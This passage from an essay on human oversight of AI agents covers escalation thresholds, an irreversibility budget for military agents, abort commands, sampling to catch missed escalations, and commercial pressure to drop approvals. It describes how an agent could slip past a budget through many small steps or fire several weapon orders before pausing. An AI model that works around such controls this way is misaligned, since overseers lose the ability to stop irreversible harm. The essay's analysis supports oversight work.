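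A strike cannot be undone once the weapon hits, so every safeguard has to work before then. Guardrails can enforce prohibitions, such as those against striking listed hospitals or firing beyond a set boundary. The closest equivalent to a rollback is an abort command, which only some weapons can receive in flight. For a planned strike, a commander should have evidence from outside the targeting system, and the weapon should not be fired if she does not respond to a request for approval. Against incoming missiles, she decides whether to switch on the defence.

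*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action receives a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must pause for human authorisation when its running total reaches a limit. This could stop an agent from committing its operators to a course that is hard to reverse through many small steps that wouldn't need approval individually. But transmitting an order to release a weapon scores 1, so with a limit of 3 an agent could transmit three such orders before pausing. A strike on an empty warehouse would also score the same as one on a crowded market. Planned strikes therefore need individual authorisation whatever the budget.

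The commander may still make the same mistake about the target as the machine, or have too little time to question its output. If she receives 100 proposed targets in a 12-hour shift, she has about seven minutes for each.

### Who writes the escalation rule

Critics can object that dividing decisions this way only moves the disputed decision somewhere less visible, because somebody still has to choose which cases reach a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, for which somebody has to choose a threshold τ, a list of irreversible actions and a cost limit. The agent escalates an action if the action's estimated chance of success, *p*, is below τ, if the action is on the list, or if it costs more than the limit.

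Each of these choices puts a price on harm. Suppose a review costs *k*, reviewers correct a share *r* of errors, and an error does harm *H*. A review is worth its cost if (1 − *p*)*rH* > *k*, which gives the threshold

τ = 1 − *k*/(*rH*)

At a benefits office, a review might cost $10 and correct half of all errors. If the office counts only the $200 it spends on fixing a wrong decision later, τ, the confidence below which a case goes to a person, is 90%. If it also counts $1,800 for the family's hardship, τ is 99%. A case in which the software is 95% confident reaches a person only under the higher threshold. An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.9 therefore leaves the family's hardship out of the calculation, perhaps without realising it.

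Listing irreversible actions also takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own labels for 481 tools with labels derived from the hints that came with those tools. For 61 tools, the two sets differed on whether the agent should ask for approval. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the labels, some of his disagreements depended on whether to assume that outsiders had seen a change before someone reversed it.

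An agent can also decide when to ask. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the company trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations because "only the user can settle" some questions of preference or intent. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Anthropic still decides, through training, how readily Claude should interrupt. An agent that is confidently wrong about what the user wants will not ask.

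The critics are right that escalation rules contain value judgements, but others can at least examine a rule that is written down. Ghanem would assign it to a named "accountable owner", independent of the team that builds or runs the models, and would record every change. That may be enough for a company's own database. In benefits decisions and warfare, the people harmed do not work for the organisation, so they or their representatives need a way to challenge the rule.

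The owner also needs to know how often the rule misses actions it should have escalated. The escalated cases don't include these misses, but reviewers can check a random sample of the actions that ran automatically. If they check 300 and find no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes among those actions is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 and find none.

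### Pressure to automate more

Commercial pressure may lead companies to abandon even a good rule. Garcia told TechTarget, "The temptation is to defer more and more to agents." Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more *pull requests* (proposed code changes). A manager who believes that figure has a strong reason to remove approvals, although those customers may have been more productive anyway, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean better software.

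Companies may also automate important decisions before they can supervise them. An article on Mondaq reports that major companies are already developing agents to orchestrate payments and give regulated advice. It argues that people can no longer follow the most complex agents in time to intervene. It proposes that other software monitor these agents and report to people, but estimates that the necessary tools are at least a year away.

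Removing a check saves money steadily but causes losses only rarely. Suppose a company escalates 40 actions a day, and each review takes ten minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. Halving the number of reviews saves $200 a day, or about $50,000 a year. If the change also causes one extra $300,000 accident every five years on average, it costs $60,000 a year, which is more than it saves. Yet in about four years out of five the company would have no such accident, so the change would look like a success and competitors that kept their reviews would seem inefficient.

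Some of the move towards automation is justified. Auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and Ghanem argues that removing needless approvals improves the ones that remain. But companies may remove checks because they are slow, without evidence that they are unnecessary. They can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what miss rate, measured on their own cases, would justify removing a check, and by giving the decision to someone who does not gain from faster work. They also need to decide what would make them restore the check, or they may do so only after an accident, as Amazon's retail business added senior sign-off after its outages.
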